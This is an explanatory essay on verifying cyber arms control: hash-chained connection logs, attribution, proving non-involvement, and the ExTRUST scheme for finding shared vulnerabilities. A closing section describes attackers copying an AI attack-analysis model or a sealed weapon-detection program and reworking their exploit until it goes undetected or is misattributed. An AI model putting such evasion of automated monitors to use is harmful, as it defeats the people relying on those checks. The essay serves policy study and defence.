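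The solution is for somebody else to keep earlier hashes. Suppose the state gives the inspectors its latest hash every midnight, and Monday's is h(1000). If the state deletes entry 600 on Wednesday and rebuilds the log, the new chain no longer leads to the value the inspectors hold, so they know that something in the first thousand entries has changed. The state could still alter Tuesday's entries before midnight on Tuesday, so more frequent handovers leave it less time to cheat. A typical hash takes only 32 bytes and reveals practically nothing about the entries behind it, so even a rival could hold it safely. A blockchain copied across several states would also work, but Reinhold and Reuter note that it needs much more storage and processing.

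Outside copies protect only what the state recorded. If the monitoring equipment skips certain connections, or the unit uses a cable that the inspectors don't know about, the log will be incomplete even though the chain is intact. Reinhold and Reuter suggest putting a hash of the logging program into the chain to show that nobody has manipulated the program. But a rigged machine could report the hash of the approved program while running another one. Inspectors would need to check and seal the equipment themselves, much as the IAEA seals machines in nuclear plants. They could also compare the total data in the log with the reading from a separate meter on the cable, which would expose large gaps but not a few missing kilobytes.

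### Attacks that nobody recognises yet

Even with a complete and accurate log, inspectors can miss zero-days because they don't know to search for them. Reinhold and Reuter propose storing the records and searching them again once the flaw becomes public. How long that takes is uncertain. They cite a 2017 study in which Ablon and Bogart at RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that zero-day exploits survive for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In any one year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a given stockpile.

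These figures are nine years old, and the delay would be shorter today if people now find flaws faster. The RAND study also counted from the discovery of a flaw, so inspectors who count from the first attack would usually have a shorter wait. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, many violations would come to light only years later, perhaps under a different government.

The longer the wait, the more data the state has to store. Metadata takes up little space but doesn't contain the exploit, so inspectors who want to search for one afterwards also need the content of the traffic. A connection that carries one gigabit per second around the clock produces 10.8 terabytes a day, or about 27,000 terabytes over 6.9 years. A wealthy state could afford to store that for a few connections. But it would also be keeping nearly seven years of its own military communications for foreign inspectors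 to search, which is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

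## What could states disclose without giving away their secrets?

At a minimum, a state can voluntarily tell others about its cyber forces and its plans for them. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European and North American states agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance so that nobody would mistake an exercise for an invasion. Reinhold and Reuter point out that states can demonstrate their good intentions by adding checks to voluntary arrangements as well as to treaties.

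The 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have agreed on 16 voluntary measures for cyberspace since 2013. Under these measures, states share national strategies and definitions, name officials to contact in a crisis, and encourage the reporting of vulnerabilities. A United Nations working group set up a worldwide directory of such contacts in 2024. In July 2025 the group agreed on a permanent successor to itself, the Global Mechanism, to begin work in 2026.

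None of these measures requires a state to reveal which exploits it holds or which networks it has entered. Officials can call each other in a crisis, but the caller can't check what the other side says. Reinhold has worked on two ways for states to disclose more. An accused state could open its connection records, and rivals could compare their exploit stockpiles without showing them to each other.

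### Finding out who attacked

Attribution means working out who carried out or ordered a cyberattack. Sven Herpig and Reinhold (2018) divide it into technical, intelligence and geopolitical parts in *Spotting the Bear*, a chapter on Russian operations for the EU Institute for Security Studies.

For technical evidence, investigators read connection logs and compare the attackers' tools with code from earlier incidents. They can also plant decoy documents that report the network address of any computer that opens them. But attackers can forge any single technical clue. They may also wait so long after breaking in that the surviving logs show only the final command.

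Intelligence can be much stronger evidence. According to press reports that Herpig and Reinhold cite, the Dutch service AIVD got into a network used by the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear and watched the group attack the US Democratic National Committee. The Dutch also had access to security cameras at the hackers' offices, so they could compare the people there with known spies.

When a state publishes an intelligence service's evidence about a cyberattack, the attackers learn how the service obtained it. American agencies left out the hard evidence when they published a report on Russian election interference in January 2017. In a poll the following year, 45 per cent of American respondents either didn't believe that Russia had tried to interfere or didn't know. The poll illustrates Herpig and Reinhold's distinction between correct and credible attribution, though it doesn't show that more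 evidence would have persuaded these respondents.

The geopolitical part is to ask who benefits from an attack, including from having someone else blamed for it. Olympic Destroyer, the software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained elements borrowed from North Korean operations, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

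Even a correct and convincing answer may not settle whether a state is legally responsible. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023) separates technical, legal and political attribution. European and Chinese experts make the same distinction in GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), and conclude that only legal attribution can establish that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act. Showing that the traffic came from the state's territory isn't enough to establish this.

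### Assuring non-involvement

Governments may have to respond before investigators finish. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies, the immediate accusation against Russia relied on the location of the attackers' network addresses. That was weak evidence, although the United States later charged Russian officers over the attack. After the Triton attack in Saudi Arabia, investigators blamed Iran. *From Cyber War to Cyber Peace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) still lists Iran as the alleged attacker, but the American government sanctioned a Russian research institute over Triton in 2020.

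Reinhold (2018), in *Rethinking the Attribution Problem*, a memo for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, therefore looks at the problem from the side of the accused. A state would keep tamper-evident logs of the connections made by its military and intelligence networks. If another state accused it of an attack, it could open the relevant records to make its innocence plausible. He sets four requirements for the records:

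- They go back far enough to satisfy the accuser.
- They cover every relevant state network, so that the accuser can't suspect a hidden one, but no civilian networks.
- They give the endpoints of every connection while protecting national secrets.
- Nobody can alter them or get around the logging.

In 2018, Reinhold wanted the records to prove non-involvement, ideally without the accuser having to trust the accused. In *Preventing the escalation of cyber conflicts*, Reinhold and Reuter (2023) claim only a plausible assurance, and accept that its effect depends on the accused state's credibility.

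An accused state would collect the records from the time of the attack from its gateways, the machines that link its military network to others. It would shorten the addresses and give the result to the accuser or a neutral body such as a UN institution. The examiner would look for connections that match the attack in time, destination and volume. The state would control the records throughout and decide what to release.

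Reinhold and Reuter base the retention period for the records on Mandiant's estimates of how long attackers go undetected. The worldwide average fell from 146 days in the company's 2016 report to 56 days in 2019. A log that covered only the average period would miss the start of many longer operations, so a state would have to keep its records considerably longer. Storing metadata alone for that long should be affordable.

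### A worked accusation

Suppose somebody attacks a power company between two and five in the morning. The company's network has the address 198.51.100.0. Its records show that the traffic came from 192.0.2.0, a network of rented servers in a neutral country. The company's government blames a rival state, which searches its military log for 198.51.100.0 during those three hours and finds nothing.

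A guilty state whose officers attacked through the rented server would get the same result as an innocent one, because the log would show only their connection to 192.0.2.0.

Reinhold and Reuter therefore also require the accused state to disclose its connections to any third-party network the attackers may have used. In this example, a search for 192.0.2.0 would find the officers' connection. Since many customers share such a network, the examiner would also compare the times and the amounts of data. But the attackers could defeat this search too by adding another server.

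| Route of the attack | Address in the military log | Search for the victim | Search for the known server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the military network | The victim's | Match | No match |
| Through one rented server | The known server's | No match | Match |
| Through two rented servers | Only that of the first, unknown server | No match | No match |
| From a contractor's office | None | No match | No match |

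If an attack passes through two rented servers, the victim knows only the one that attacked it. The victim needs the neutral country to reveal who connected to that server, and the country may refuse or have no records.

Reinhold and Reuter accept that there is no technical solution for a state that acts through proxies, meaning outside hackers or other people's computers. They expect that a large operation would still leave some traces, because military hackers spend years preparing and keep a channel to the target open. Other states' intelligence services or the country's own civil society might also expose it. Some guilty states would therefore probably be found out, but a careful one could still have a log that shows no sign of the operation.

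How much a clean log should reassure the victim depends on how often a guilty state would have one. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival did it, and that an innocent rival would certainly have a clean log. A clean log then lowers the victim's estimate only to 51 per cent if 70 per cent of guilty states would also have one, but to 23 per cent if just 20 per cent would. Nobody knows the real share, but Reinhold and Reuter describe attacks through systems in other countries as quite common.

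A state could also filter its log by leaving out certain addresses or a whole gateway. Reinhold and Reuter reply that the victim can find the missing connections by comparing the log with its own records. This comparison works for direct attacks, but if the attack went through a rented server, the victim's records contain only the server's address.

They also suggest running the logging program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields programs from tampering. But Reinhold, Kühn, Günther, Schneider and Reuter (2023), in *ExTRUST*, reject this technology for use between states, because each state would have to trust the country that makes the chips not to build in a back door. The same objection applies to using it for the log.

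The remaining check on lying is a state's credibility. If a later investigation shows that a state lied, its future assurances will be worthless, which Reinhold and Reuter think gives states a long-term reason to be honest. This incentive is weak for a government that its rivals already distrust, and the proposal is meant for states that distrust each other. An innocent state may also have good reason to keep its log closed, since the records could expose its spying on a third country. Shortening the addresses in the log reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

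The proposal would be stronger as part of a treaty. Reinhold and Reuter suggest that members could commit to keeping such logs and let neutral inspectors visit the gateways. Inspectors could then look for filters and unlogged connections before anyone made an accusation. Inspections would help against falsified logs, but not against attacks launched from a contractor's office.

### Why states keep vulnerabilities secret

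A state that keeps a vulnerability secret leaves its own citizens exposed to it. For example, after somebody stole and leaked EternalBlue, the American exploit for Microsoft Windows that helped NotPetya spread, attackers also used it for WannaCry, which encrypted files around the world in 2017 and demanded a ransom.

In 2018, Matthias Schulze and Reinhold analysed the choice between secrecy and disclosure as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Yet both would be better off if they both cooperated than if they both refused.

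In this example, which uses invented numbers, two rivals each hold a stock of vulnerabilities. A state that reports its stock to the software makers loses 1 point on balance because it gives up ways to attack. Its rival gains 3 points because it is now safe from those attacks.

| | Rival reports | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **State reports** | 2 points each | State −1, rival 3 |
| **State keeps** | State 3, rival −1 | 0 points each |

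The state is one point better off keeping its stock, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both keep their stocks and get 0 when they could have had 2.

The dilemma is weaker for a vulnerability that both states hold. A single report removes it from both stockpiles, so neither state gains an advantage. The vulnerability is also worth less to each state than it thinks, because the other has probably protected its own systems against it. But the states would first have to find out which vulnerabilities they share, and neither can ask about one without revealing it.

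### ExTRUST

Reinhold, Kühn and colleagues designed ExTRUST to find these shared vulnerabilities without revealing the rest. First, every state has to describe the same flaw in the same way. Their identifier combines the affected product, the type of weakness, and the name of the faulty function in the code. For one known flaw in a TP-Link router, these are the router's firmware, weakness class 120 (copying data without checking that it fits) and the function "copy_msg_element".

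Two experts have to arrive at exactly the same identifier, and nobody has tested how often they would. Software makers often remove function names from their products, so two states might well label the same function differently. The team can accept missed matches, but false matches are more serious because they could lead a state to give up a vulnerability that nobody else had.

In a first prototype, each state calculates a hash of its identifier and stores it on a blockchain that all participants share. Identical hashes reveal a match. But any state can calculate hashes for likely identifiers and look for them in its own copy of the blockchain without the others noticing.

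The team estimates that there are about 2^81 possible identifiers, which would be far too many to try, though a later passage gives a much smaller figure. But an attacker who targets one product needs to test far fewer. If the software has 50,000 functions and there are 512 types of weakness, there are about 26 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can test in about a minute.

The main version uses multi-party computation, a form of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. The states' computers work on encoded values, and the encoding hides whether a value stands for 0 or 1. Together the computers merge the states' sorted lists, which puts identical identifiers next to each other, and then compare adjacent entries.

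Each state also supplies two random numbers for each vulnerability it lists. The computation returns the first if no other state holds the vulnerability and the second if at least one does. It shuffles all the returned numbers and shows them to everyone, but only the state that supplied a number knows what it means. States with shorter lists pad them with random entries to hide the size of their stockpiles.

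Suppose three states take part:

| State | Vulnerabilities submitted | What the state learns |
|---|---|---|
| A | Router, browser, mail server | Someone else has the router and browser flaws |
| B | Router, phone | Someone else has the router flaw |
| C | Browser, database | Someone else has the browser flaw |

State A doesn't learn whether B or C holds the router flaw, and nobody else learns that A has a flaw in a mail server. With only two participants, a match would identify the other holder.

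Reinhold, Kühn and colleagues estimated the running time with a random circuit that had as many of the costly operations as the real one. They used five servers with a simulated long-distance connection between them. The results, in minutes, depend on the number of states and the maximum number of vulnerabilities per state:

| Vulnerabilities per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
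|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

Even the slowest case takes just over eight hours. States might run the comparison only once a week, so speed is unlikely to stop them from using it.

### How a state could cheat

A state can withhold its best vulnerabilities without the others noticing, because ExTRUST never checks a state's list against its actual stockpile. The system can therefore help states reduce their stockpiles, but it can't verify a limit on them.

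A state can also include guesses in its list, although multi-party computation prevents it from testing millions of them in private. If a guess matches, the state learns that someone probably knows of a flaw in that function, and its own experts can start looking there. Submitting many guesses would at least attract attention, because the participants learn the length of the longest list and submitted entries stay in the system.

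A guess can also serve as a bluff. Suppose state C suspects that A has a flaw in a popular firewall and submits the right identifier without knowing how to use the flaw. State A sees a match, concludes that its secret is out and reports the flaw. C has then disarmed A without giving up anything of its own. The team describes this trick for the blockchain version, but hiding the inputs doesn't prevent it. They also describe a variant that reports a match only when at least three states hold a vulnerability, so C would need an accomplice.

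Finally, a state may learn of a match and refuse to disclose the vulnerability. ExTRUST doesn't require it to report the flaw, so it could quietly protect its own computers and keep the exploit for use against countries outside the system. But the other holder also sees the match, and a report from either state is enough to get the flaw fixed. This makes ExTRUST more robust than an agreement that needs every member to act.

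### What AI changes

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Weapons*, expect AI to make attribution harder. A system that analyses attacks automatically may blame the wrong state because its training data is poor or someone planted false evidence. If attackers obtain the model and its training data, they can build a copy and adjust their attack until the copy misses it or blames someone else. If an automated defence strikes back, the government may be unable to explain the decision to the other side during a crisis.

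AI also makes arms control harder, since states can copy models and training data as easily as other software. A model's capability depends heavily on its training, so inspectors would learn little from the program code alone. Reinhold and Reuter raise the possibility of regulating the trade in training data, but leave open whether that would work.

They also see ways AI could help. It can recognise modified copies of known attack code, which would make it easier to trace how cyber weapons spread. It might identify attackers by their unconscious habits, and it could search states' voluntary declarations for anomalies.

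Their most ambitious idea is a sealed program that examines software and reports only whether it is a weapon. The owner wouldn't have to show the code to a foreign inspector, and hashes would reveal any change to the sealed program. But hashes can't show whether the program was trained properly, and the states would first need to agree on what counts as a weapon. A state with a copy of the program could also rewrite its exploit until the program no longer classified it as a weapon. Reinhold and Reuter expect attackers to use the same method against AI defences.

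AI has become much better at finding vulnerabilities since the ExTRUST paper appeared in 2023, and this may also change what states stockpile. If rival states use similar tools on the same software, they will probably find the same flaws more often, so ExTRUST would produce more matches. No government publishes its stockpile, so this is an inference. States that expect the vulnerabilities they hold to become useless sooner might be more willing to report them, but they might also be tempted to use them while they still work.
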